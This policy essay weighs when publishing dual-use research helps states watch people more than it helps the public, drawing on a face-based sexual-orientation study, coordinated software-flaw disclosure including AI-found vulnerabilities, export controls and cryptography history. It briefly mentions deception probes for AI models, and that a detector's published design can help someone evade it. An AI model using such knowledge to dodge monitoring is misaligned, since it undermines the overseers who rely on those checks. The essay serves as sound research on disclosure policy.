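Wang and Kosinski (2018) took 35,326 pictures of white Americans from public profiles on a dating site. They ran the pictures through a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities, and predicted sexual orientation from the features it had already learned. The method is much the same as training a probe on a language model's activations. Wang and Kosinski also asked people to judge the photographs. Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) gives the study's results as AUROCs.

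| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People, one photograph | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Software, one photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Software, five photographs | 0.91 | 0.83 |

An AUROC measures only ranking, so the 0.91 doesn't mean that the software classified 91% of men correctly. Suppose 5% of men are gay, the two groups' scores form bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is halfway between their peaks. The software would then classify 83% of the men in each group correctly, but about 80% of those it flagged as gay would be straight. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) criticise the study partly for this reason in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*. They also object to dividing everyone into gay and straight, and suggest that the software should at least be able to return "unsure" as a result.

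The fiercest dispute was about what the software had detected. A second program used only the shape and position of facial features, and the outline of the face alone gave an AUROC of 0.75 for men. Wang and Kosinski argued that people can't easily change this outline, and that the result therefore supported a theory that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and the face.

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offered a simpler explanation. In the averaged pictures, straight women seemed to wear more makeup than lesbians, and straight men were less likely to wear glasses than gay men. Camera angle could also change the apparent shape of a face, since a picture taken from below makes the chin look larger. They then asked people about their grooming and way of life. Answers to eight yes-or-no questions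 predicted women's sexual orientation with an AUROC of 0.70, almost as well as the software did from one photograph.

Leuner repeated the study for a master's thesis in South Africa, using 20,910 dating photographs of people of any race or country. The neural network's accuracy was 68% for men and 77% for women. A program that used only facial shape scored 62% and 72%. Another program, given pictures too blurred to show more than the main colours of the face and background, scored 63% and 72%, which is hard to explain by facial shape.

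Other tests by Leuner went against the critics. The angle of the head wasn't correlated with sexual orientation, and the software gave the same answers for the critics' own portraits despite changes in makeup, glasses, facial hair and camera angle, though that set of portraits was very small. Leuner concludes that dating pictures do reveal something about sexual orientation, but that it is unclear how much comes from the face and how much from the way people present themselves. In their *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang count this study and a second one from 2022 as successful replications. Both support the claim that the software works on such photographs, but Leuner's leaves the hormone theory unproven.

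Whether people can protect themselves depends on what the software responds to. If it responds to grooming and the choice of photograph, it may fail on a passport picture, and people might learn to confuse it. If it responds to bone structure, neither is true. Gay people could learn from the warning that they were in danger, but its explanation of the danger was doubtful.

### Whether the warning protected anyone

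Wang and Kosinski argued that policymakers, the public and gay people urgently needed to hear about risks they might already face. The materials for their study were easy to get, so a government with a few competent engineers could have done the same. Leuner notes that gay people can face the death penalty in at least eight countries. Wang and Kosinski also released anonymised data and analysis code, which let other researchers check the numbers.

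Alexander Todorov, one of the critics, called the implications of such "face reading" morally abhorrent. He argued that merely discussing it could encourage repressive governments to try it, even if it doesn't work. Leuner adds that people in a targeted group may be afraid simply because they believe a government can do this. As with the polygraph, a bad test can do harm if people trust it, and a high headline figure in a published study gives them a reason to trust it.

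The study's benefit to the public is harder to identify. The *Author Note* lists press coverage and a prize-winning thesis on the legal implications, so the study did start a discussion. The most obvious candidate for a protective rule that it might have prompted is in the EU's AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's sexual orientation. The study may have helped make that danger vivid to lawmakers. However, the EU had already given data about sexual orientation special legal protection in 2016, the year before the study appeared, so it already recognized that such information was sensitive. Crediting the study with the ban would require evidence from the ban's drafting history.

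The publishers' new rules are also hard to credit to the study, because those reported by Times Higher Education came in response to the persecution of Uyghurs and dealt largely with consent. A consent rule would do little about software that a government runs on its own citizens' photographs.

The reports on face datasets had clearer effects. Microsoft removed its dataset within days of a newspaper report on who was using it. In *Creative Commons Biometrics*, Harvey recalls that a report on IBM's use of a million people's faces led to a class action, and that Exposing.ai created a search engine that lets people check whether their Flickr photos are in a dataset. Harvey also thinks that little changed overall, which fits what Peng and colleagues found. Still, these reports named institutions that could be asked to stop what they were doing, whereas Wang and Kosinski warned about what some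 unnamed government might do. Someone who wants to warn the public about AI lie detectors would probably achieve more by finding out which agencies are buying them than by building a more accurate one.

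## Disclosure rules in security research and cryptography

The reports on face datasets achieved most when they reached an institution that could act, as when Microsoft took its pictures down. Software security researchers have a routine for reaching such an institution. When they find a flaw in a program, they usually tell its maker in private, allow a fixed time for a repair, and then tell everyone else. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, works only if someone can fix the problem, and governments can exploit the delay. It still looks attractive for alignment research with a dangerous side, because the public eventually gets the knowledge.

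### One flaw, from discovery to publication

In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, found a flaw in wolfSSL, a free cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates browsers use to check that a website belongs to a particular bank or email provider. A customer could have typed a password into a fake site that looked genuine.

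Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company handles such a finding. Its staff or an outside security firm first reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is. They check whether a fix already exists, then send a detailed private report to the software's maintainers. The wolfSSL flaw now has a patch and a public catalogue number, CVE-2026-5194. Anthropic withheld its full technical analysis until after the patch to give users time to install it.

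The software industry's convention is to publish the details of a flaw 90 days after its discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, follows a slightly different and precisely defined version, in which the 90 days start when the team reports the flaw to the maker (Google Project Zero, 2019). Since July 2025, the team has also announced its reports within about a week of making them, naming the maker, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details (Willis, 2025).

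| When the maker releases a fix | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Day 50 | Day 80 |
| Day 89 | Day 119 |
| Day 100, having promised it before the deadline | Day 120 |
| No fix expected by day 104 | Day 90 |
| Never, because the maker declines to fix it | Once the maker declines |

The 30-day wait after a fix is a compromise because many people are slow to install updates, but defenders also need the details. A longer wait would mostly hide those details from defenders, since attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the patch repaired. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days to fix it.

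### Whether publication makes companies repair flaws

A company pays to fix a flaw in its software, but its customers suffer most of the harm if a criminal finds the flaw first. As long as the flaw is secret, the company has little reason to hurry. A disclosure deadline gives it one, because customers will soon learn about the flaw whether or not the company has patched it.

For over a decade, Google's researchers had let software makers choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Makers have been much quicker under the 90-day deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws Project Zero has counted since February 2015, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day extension. Only 60, about 3%, became public without a patch. One company's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another company doubled the frequency of its security updates.

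These figures come from the team that designed the policy, and they lack a comparison group. The team also acknowledges that some companies put Project Zero's reports ahead of reports without a deadline, so part of the gain may come from delaying fixes for flaws that other researchers reported. However, there is independent evidence from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), who found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that publishing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Publication, or the threat of it, therefore seems to get flaws repaired.

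Publishing an unpatched flaw could also help attackers. Project Zero argues that publishing makes little difference, because a report usually covers one step of an attack that needs several, and anyone able to work out the other steps could probably have found a different flaw. Philosophybear made a similar argument about intelligence agencies and the lie-detection experiment. The argument is convincing for skilled attackers, who are the most likely to work for a state. Even so, Project Zero has made exceptions. It allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that were unusually hard to fix.

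### Flaws the US government keeps

A government that finds a software flaw can keep it secret and use it to break into phones and computers. Such a flaw is called a zero-day while the software's maker doesn't know about it. The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

The current charter is the U.S. Government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). It favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The procedure works as follows:

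1. The agency that found the flaw submits it and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. A secretariat, run by the National Security Agency (NSA), notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Any agency with an interest has five business days to agree or object.
4. If they can't agree after further discussion, a review board drawn from ten departments and agencies votes. An agency that loses can appeal.
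5. If the decision is to disclose, the submitting agency tells the maker, within seven business days when possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The board includes the CIA and the Department of Defense, but also the Treasury and the Department of Commerce, which have more reason to care about secure software. Nobody from outside the government has a vote.

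In practice, the process has been less orderly than the charter suggests. Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* reports that it began in 2010 but stayed secret until 2014, and that agencies largely failed to follow it in its first years. A flaw can also be exempt from review if the government bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign partner on similar terms. A seller who wants to sell the same flaw to several governments will insist on such an agreement, so the exemption may cover many of the flaws that matter most for surveillance.

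Officials have long claimed that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. The only official count so far is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, 10 of which it had considered in earlier years. It doesn't know how many of the 39 have been patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. The number it withheld is secret, so nobody outside the government can check the 90% claim.

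How much this secrecy costs the public depends on how often someone else finds the same flaw. A 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined a private collection of zero-days and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of them in a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked at flaws reported to software makers and put the figure at 15% to 20%. If the yearly rate r stays constant, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within n years is

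1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

RAND also found that such flaws last about seven years on average. Over that time, the chance that someone else finds a flaw an agency is keeping is 34% at RAND's rate and 68% at a rate of 15%. The two studies used very different collections of flaws, so the true figure for government flaws could lie outside this range.

A secret flaw can also leak. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Within weeks, the WannaCry attack used the tool to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

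AI makes the old procedure harder to run because a monthly meeting can't weigh thousands of flaws one at a time. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the US government must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret, because AI will discover so many. Daniel knows the process well, having served as President Obama's cybersecurity adviser.

### China's 48-hour rule

The American process covers flaws that the government finds or acquires, while China's government also collects flaws that companies find. Under a rule in force since September 2021, companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Researchers may not publish a flaw before there is a patch unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not release code that shows how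 to exploit the flaw.

On paper this resembles coordinated disclosure, in which a private report is followed by a patch and then publication, but it also gives unpatched flaws to a state that hacks people. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of hand* that the ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and China's national cyber-emergency centre. The centre's partners with access to the reports include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security (a civilian intelligence service) and a known military contractor with links to a major hack in the United States.

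The Chinese government takes the duty to report seriously. In late 2021 a security team at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in many other programs. The team told the American foundation that maintains Log4j, as coordinated disclosure calls for. Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with the company because it had not told the ministry.

There is less direct evidence that China uses the reports for hacking. Microsoft observed that Chinese groups were using more zero-days in the rule's first year and called the increase a "likely" result of the rule. Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The intelligence service also runs its own database, to which 151 security companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, so it would not run short of flaws without the new rule.

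Foreign companies with Chinese subsidiaries face a further difficulty because US export rules restrict some of the same information. Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* warns that a multinational will struggle to comply with both sets of rules in the two days available.

The Chinese rule shows a risk of applying coordinated disclosure to AI research. If a law required researchers to report dual-use findings to a ministry before publishing them, a security service could learn about a new way to profile people months before the public did. The service would gain more from the private report than from an ordinary paper.

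### Project Glasswing

Until recently, people found nearly all software flaws. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, AI discovered its first previously unknown flaw in 2024, and for most of 2025 its discoveries numbered in the single or double digits. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found over 500. Mythos Preview then found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

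Anthropic initially withheld Mythos Preview from the public. In April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Project Glasswing extends coordinated disclosure from a single flaw to a tool that finds flaws. People who can repair the software get the tool first, while attackers have to wait for it or build their own.

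By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the numbers fell steeply at each stage.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
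| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and this severe | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, some of them unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic says this is because most reports were still well within their 90 days, some patches come out without an announcement, and volunteer maintainers can't keep up. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Rich companies were struggling too. ProPublica describes Microsoft as "racing to fix weaknesses" that the model was finding in its code.

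In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking everyone to trust data it wouldn't release. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, since coordinated disclosure depends on keeping them secret until they are fixed. That reason doesn't apply to its totals, which an outside auditor could check without revealing any flaws.

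The defenders' head start is also short. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, to find new flaws. Anyone can run an open-weight model without a company monitoring them. A few months can still help, because a patch written in that time will protect the people who install it even when attackers have similar tools.

The US government has created Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearing house that collects reports of AI-discovered flaws, removes duplicates and passes the flaws to software makers. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) lists its managers as the Treasury, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War. The NSA is part of the Department of War, and Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* notes that the order creating Gold Eagle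 gave the NSA's director a consulting role.

A clearing house can help tired maintainers a great deal, but a company thinking of taking part should ask who can read its reports before there is a patch. The 2017 charter offers little protection. It treats a flaw as publicly known once the software's maker is aware of it, and publicly known flaws don't go before the review board. On a plain reading, the board would have no say over whether an agency used a reported flaw before it was patched. Gold Eagle differs greatly from China's rule because it is voluntary and exists to get flaws fixed, but both give a government access to unpatched flaws.

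### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments have also tried to stop surveillance tools from spreading. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods among about 40 countries. In the early 2010s, journalists and researchers discovered that European companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. In response, the members added two kinds of surveillance technology to the control list in December 2013, equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale and technology related to "intrusion software". Security researchers objected strongly to the second addition.

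The text defined intrusion software, roughly, as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and then either extracts or changes data or makes a program run someone else's instructions. The members controlled the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not control the software itself, because then any victim who took an infected laptop abroad could have violated export controls.

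Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) explained in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* why the arrangement's definition of intrusion software was too broad. Researchers write programs that defeat protections to show that a flaw is real. A police force's spyware and a researcher's demonstration can use the same technique, so a definition based on technique covers both.

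The control on knowledge directly threatened coordinated disclosure. A researcher who reports a flaw to a foreign company has to explain how an attack would work, and under the new text that explanation could require an export licence. Published information was exempt, so a researcher might have needed a licence to warn the company privately first, but not to publish the flaw.

The United States proposed its version of the rule in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments, most of them critical. Companies worried that they would need licences to share information about attacks with their own foreign staff. The US government withdrew the proposal and reopened talks with the other members. Security experts such as Katie Moussouris advised its delegation.

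In December 2017 the members changed the text to exempt knowledge shared for responding to attacks or for "vulnerability disclosure", which covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or analysing the flaw with them. They also narrowed the control on software to tools that command and control intrusion software. The earlier wording was vaguer and referred to operating and communicating with it. The United States adopted a version of these controls in 2021.

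The revised text protects researchers better, but it is hard to show that the controls protected the targets of spyware. A licence system stops only the sales that a government wants to stop. Italy, for example, granted one of its own spyware companies, Hacking Team, a broad export licence under the new rules in 2015. It revoked the licence in 2016, after leaked company files revealed customers such as Sudan.

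Anyone drafting a rule against surveillance uses of alignment research would face the same definition problem. A ban on exporting "software that infers a person's intentions from text" would cover both a secret police tool and the Gemini probes used to detect cyberattacks. The Wassenaar members improved their text by specifying the purpose of an exchange and who receives the information, and a rule for probes would need to do the same.

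### The NSA and the cryptographers

In cryptography, the state worried that the public would use published research, whereas researchers in the cases so far worried about its use by a state. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, had a near monopoly on serious American cryptography until the 1970s, when academics began to publish encryption methods that the agency might not be able to break.

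The most important idea was public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976). Before then, two people who wanted to write in secret first had to agree on a key, for example by courier. Diffie and Hellman showed how strangers could agree on one even while an eavesdropper listened to the whole exchange.

Alice and Bob first choose two public numbers, a prime p and a base g. Alice picks a secret number a and Bob picks a secret number b. They then send each other

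A = gᵃ mod p and B = gᵇ mod p

where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. Alice computes Bᵃ mod p and Bob computes Aᵇ mod p. Both results equal gᵃᵇ mod p, which becomes their key. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, Alice sends 8, Bob sends 19, and both end up with 2. The eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trial and error, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer.

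In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), warning that publishing cryptography research or presenting it at international meetings could break the export laws on weapons. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, and the agency denied having prompted the letter, but it still frightened people. At a conference that October, Martin Hellman presented papers for two of his students on the advice of a Stanford lawyer, who thought the university could defend a professor more easily.

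The following year, the government imposed secrecy orders on the computer scientist George Davida and another inventor, who had both applied for patents on encryption devices. The orders forbade them to discuss their own work. The government lifted the orders after protests in the press and from Davida's university.

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then argued publicly that open research could damage national security. Foreign governments might adopt better codes, and academics might unknowingly reveal methods that the agency relied on. The NSA had reason to worry, because stronger codes abroad would reduce the intelligence it could gather, including about hostile armies.

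### Voluntary review

Inman preferred a compromise to a fight over free speech. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended that authors voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask authors to change or withhold a paper, but they could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought restraints were unnecessary and would slow research that people needed to protect their privacy.

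Some researchers sent in their papers and others ignored the scheme. A case from 1989 shows that the NSA could persuade a company to withhold a paper but could not always stop it from circulating. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977, was by then working for Xerox and had designed new encryption methods. Xerox submitted his paper to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, complied. But a reviewer had already given a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Merkle formally published the work soon afterwards.

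Voluntary review thus worked best on people who depended on government funding. It could delay a paper but couldn't recall one already in circulation. Alignment researchers considering a similar scheme would also need a different reviewer. A security agency can reasonably judge whether a paper helps foreign spies, but it is a poor judge of whether the paper would help security agencies watch citizens, because it would be reviewing its own future tools.

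### The court cases

In the 1990s the dispute moved from papers to computer code. US export law treated encryption software as a weapon, so posting a program online, where foreigners could download it, could count as arms trafficking.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as both a paper and a program. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. A panel of appeals judges agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

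Philip Karn's case showed how odd the old export rules were. The State Department let him export *Applied Cryptography*, Schneier's textbook with encryption programs printed in the back, but not a floppy disk containing the same programs. A judge sided with the government in 1996. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his course website, also lost at first, but in 2000 an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

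The Supreme Court never took up the question, so the law remained less clear than supporters of open cryptography sometimes suggest. In practice they won, because from January 2000 anyone could publish encryption source code online after notifying the government. Companies had also wanted the change, because weak encryption made American software harder to sell abroad.

Withholding the research would have hurt the public much more than the state. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, had discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept them secret until 1997. Publishing the research gave everyone else knowledge the agencies already had. That knowledge now protects bank payments and private messages from criminals as well as governments.

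Open research also helped expose a suspicious government standard. In 2006 the United States adopted a method for generating random numbers, Dual_EC_DRBG, that the NSA had promoted. The following year Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose certain of its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done this, and the standards agency withdrew the method. Without published cryptography, few people outside the agencies could have recognised the danger.

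### Cryptography as politics

Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, thought his colleagues had become complacent after these victories. His paper *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), written in response to Snowden's revelations, argues that "cryptography rearranges power" by determining who can do what with which information, and that choosing a research problem is therefore a political choice, even if the work looks like pure mathematics.

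One of Rogaway's examples is identity-based encryption, which lets people send an encrypted message using only the recipient's email address. The scheme is convenient and its mathematics is elegant, but a central authority issues everyone's secret key and can therefore read everyone's messages. Rogaway compares it with David Chaum's work in the 1980s on untraceable email, which tried to hide even who was writing to whom.

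Rogaway wants cryptographers to work more on tools that resist mass surveillance, think hard before accepting military money, and consider how people will use their inventions. He doesn't want them to publish less. Other researchers may reasonably object that they can't predict the uses of basic mathematics, and that military money has paid for some of the research that protects privacy today. But his question about who gains power is also useful for sorting alignment research. Clio, for example, has both privacy safeguards and the ability to link conversations to accounts, and these shift power in opposite directions.

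### What nobody can patch

Coordinated disclosure is a poor precedent for surveillance of people because it relies on a software maker who can repair the flaw. No one can issue a fix that stops a probe from detecting in someone's writing that they dislike their government, or that stops a face from revealing someone's ethnicity. People can hide some signals, for instance by leaving out an emoji or disguising a photograph, but they have to know which signals matter and keep hiding them for years. They also can't change the messages and pictures that others have already collected.

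This difference weakens both the delay and the threat of publication. A 90-day delay protects software users because the maker can write a patch in the meantime. The same delay before publishing a method that reads political loyalty would protect hardly anyone unless lawmakers or companies acted in that time, and lawmakers rarely act in three months. Publication at the deadline would also achieve less. It can shame a company into fixing its program because the company fears losing customers, but a security service that reads dissidents' messages doesn't face that pressure.

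Software repairs also have limits. Some devices never get updates, and a spy agency that has stored encrypted messages can read them later if someone breaks the encryption. But software repairs usually work, whereas with human traits there is usually nothing to repair.

Some alignment research concerns flaws that someone can fix. Annamalai and colleagues found a way to extract medical histories through Clio, told Anthropic, and then published. Coordinated disclosure suited that case because Anthropic could change the system. It would also suit someone who discovered how to bypass a chatbot's safeguards.

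When a method infers things about people from what they write, the closest equivalent to a patch is keeping the text away from whoever would analyze it. A state can't run a probe on messages it can't decrypt, or obtain chat logs that a company has already deleted. Before publishing a new way to profile chatbot users, researchers could therefore warn the companies that store the conversations and ask them to collect less data and delete it sooner.

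## When publication helps the watchers more than the watched

Shevlane and Dafoe explained in a 2020 paper why publication often protects people in software security but can endanger them in other fields. Most of their examples involve criminals, propagandists or hostile armies, but their questions also apply to a government that watches its own citizens.

### What decides who gains

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of research will, on balance, increase its misuse or reduce it. An attacker gains little from a paper if they would have discovered its contents independently or got them from another attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. The attacker must also be able to apply the paper, which depends on whether anyone on their side reads and understands research, whether the paper contains everything needed for an attack, and whether knowledge meant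 for defence also works for attack. The design of a detector, for example, can help someone evade it.

Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to apply it. How much publication helps them also depends on how many people will then start work on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. A website's owner can change its code for every user at once, whereas a new lock has to be fitted to each door separately.

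If the state is the attacker and the population is the defender, the attacker also writes the laws and can forbid defences such as strong encryption. But the state may also be protecting the people it watches, as when police act on a threat of a school shooting, so what helps the state doesn't always harm the public. The population also has no laboratory of its own. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the defender against machine-written propaganda may be a company like Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and might well make the relevant discovery itself. People whose government reads their messages have no such defender unless the company that carries the messages takes their side.

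Publication is also likely to do more good against censorship than against surveillance, because censorship is easier to detect. Users may notice it, and outsiders can test a chatbot for it. Users usually don't notice surveillance, and outsiders can't test a system hidden in a police building.

### A rule borrowed from software security

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics also borrowed from that field. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a model built to write fake news, so that others could prepare defences. Richard Socher of Salesforce first criticised OpenAI's delay by saying such models weren't dangerous. He later said the danger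 was a reason for openness, as in security research. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against this borrowing because few other fields have a remedy as quick, complete and easy to distribute as a software patch. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. In the 1960s, a paper on uranium enrichment would have helped a country build a nuclear bomb but not improve its bunkers.

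Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the master-key case, because it exploits social habits that are hard to change. Criminals once used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which hardly anyone would want to change. Software might detect such fakes, but using it could require monitoring everyone's calls, which would itself be surveillance. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

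The borrowed argument, that publication helps defenders more than attackers, is still common. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which studies how people can manipulate the sources that AI search engines cite, defends publication by arguing that companies already sell such manipulation, that defenders need the measurements more than manipulators do, and that withholding them would leave everyone else without evidence. This is convincing for search engines because their owners can change how the engines choose sources. It would be much harder to show that defenders gain more from a method that reads citizens' loyalties.

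### Strong, middling and weak services

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, in which an attacker can apply a publication but could not have made the discovery. A simple formula shows why this zone lies in the middle. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the release of open-weight models rather than papers, but the same arithmetic works for both. Someone who doesn't get a model at its release may still build, steal or buy an equivalent later. If the chance of this stays constant over time, at a rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years. After t years, release has added

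gain = q·e^(−λt)

to that person's abilities, where q is how useful the model is to them and e^(−λt) is the chance that they would still lack an equivalent. In one of Commey's examples, an adversary would wait five years on average and a defender eight months. With q = 1 for both, release has added 0.82 to the adversary's abilities after one year but only 0.22 to the defender's.

The table applies the formula to three imaginary security services, one year after a paper on profiling people appears. All the inputs are invented.

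| Service | Average wait without the paper | λ | q | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large intelligence agency | 6 months | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| National police force with a few engineers | 2 years | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.49 |
| Small-town police | 5 years | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The agency gains little because it would soon have had the method anyway, and the small-town police gain little because they can't do much with a paper. If the researchers also released finished software, the town's q might rise to 0.6, which would raise its gain to 0.49, the same as the national force's.

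Philosophybear and Google's Project Zero both defended publication partly by arguing that capable attackers don't need it. That is probably true of the large agency, but their argument overlooks the national police force. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about propaganda, and want researchers to consider all the likely wrongdoers, not just the most capable.

However, weaker services depend less on papers than they once did. Hussain and Vincent, who tested how readily ChatGPT helps with surveillance, cite research showing that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could classify text well enough for many practical purposes after seeing a few examples. They also cite a warning that governments could use this ability to identify political dissent. A police force that can give a chatbot written instructions has less use for a paper on probes, even if a probe would be cheaper to run.

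### The cases compared

The reasons in this table come from the evidence on each case, but the ratings are judgments. The last column covers only surveillance, censorship and the defences against them. Like Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, it leaves out wider benefits such as safer AI.

| Published work | Would states have it anyway? | Can a state apply it? | Can people defend themselves? | Who gains more? |
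|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probes for AI models | Mostly: the basic idea dates from 2015 | Poorly: it needs new labels and may not detect human lies | Partly: published error rates help people contest a score | Neither gains much |
| Philosophybear's probe on human statements | Mostly: a competent engineer could rebuild it | Poorly: it needs statements already known to be true or false | Poorly: few people can write guardedly for years | States, slightly |
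| Dashboard of users' traits | Mostly: a language model can guess traits from text | Fairly well, with access to the chatbot's servers | Partly: users can see and correct the estimates if the company shows them | The public, slightly |
| Clio | Mostly: similar tools were already public | Well, but only with chat logs | Partly: outsiders can test its safeguards, and companies can delete logs | The public |
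| Training chatbots to refuse | Partly: Chinese companies have capable researchers, but the methods were public | Very well: a Chinese national standard relies on it | Partly: outsiders can undo it in open-weight models | States |
| General computer vision | Partly: large states do their own research | Well, with cameras and databases | Poorly: people can't change their faces | States |
| Face datasets | Partly: many states hold identity photographs | Very well: the pictures are ready for training | Poorly: nobody can recall the copies | States and their suppliers |
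| Study of sexual orientation and faces | Mostly: the materials were easy to get | Partly: most people it flagged would be straight | Poorly: a ban helps only if the state obeys it | States, slightly |
| Software flaws, after a private warning | Partly: outsiders sometimes find the same flaw | Well, until users install the patch | Well: updates spread the patch | The public |
| Public-key cryptography | Yes: GCHQ had it first | Poorly: it makes interception harder | Very well: it is a defence | The public, by far |

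The public tends to gain more where a decent defence exists, as Shevlane and Dafoe would predict. How much a state gains depends more on whether it can use the work as published. Face datasets and refusal training needed little adaptation, while philosophybear's probe would need a supply of verified statements that few police forces have.

The rating for refusal training is the most likely to mislead, because it leaves out the protection the training gives the public. The public probably benefits more from the training than censors do. The rating for deception probes could change soon as researchers improve the probes.

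### The case for openness

If a company keeps its safety methods secret, outsiders can't tell whether its safety claims are true. Cooney and colleagues found the discrepancy in Apollo Research's results only because the code was public. Even careful work can need several rounds of correction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, gives an example. In 2023 one team explained how small neural networks had learned an algebraic task. In 2024 another team argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. A company could make a similar mistake in a claim that affects people's safety, such as an announcement that its new model contains no sign of deception.

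The survey calls interpretability methods "inherently dual-use" but argues against restricting the research for that reason, because openness lets others replicate results and find failures. The misuse it discusses there mostly involves people trying to get around a model's safeguards. A company can respond to that by adding other safeguards, but this may not help when a government uses the methods to watch people, so the survey's conclusion is less secure in that case.

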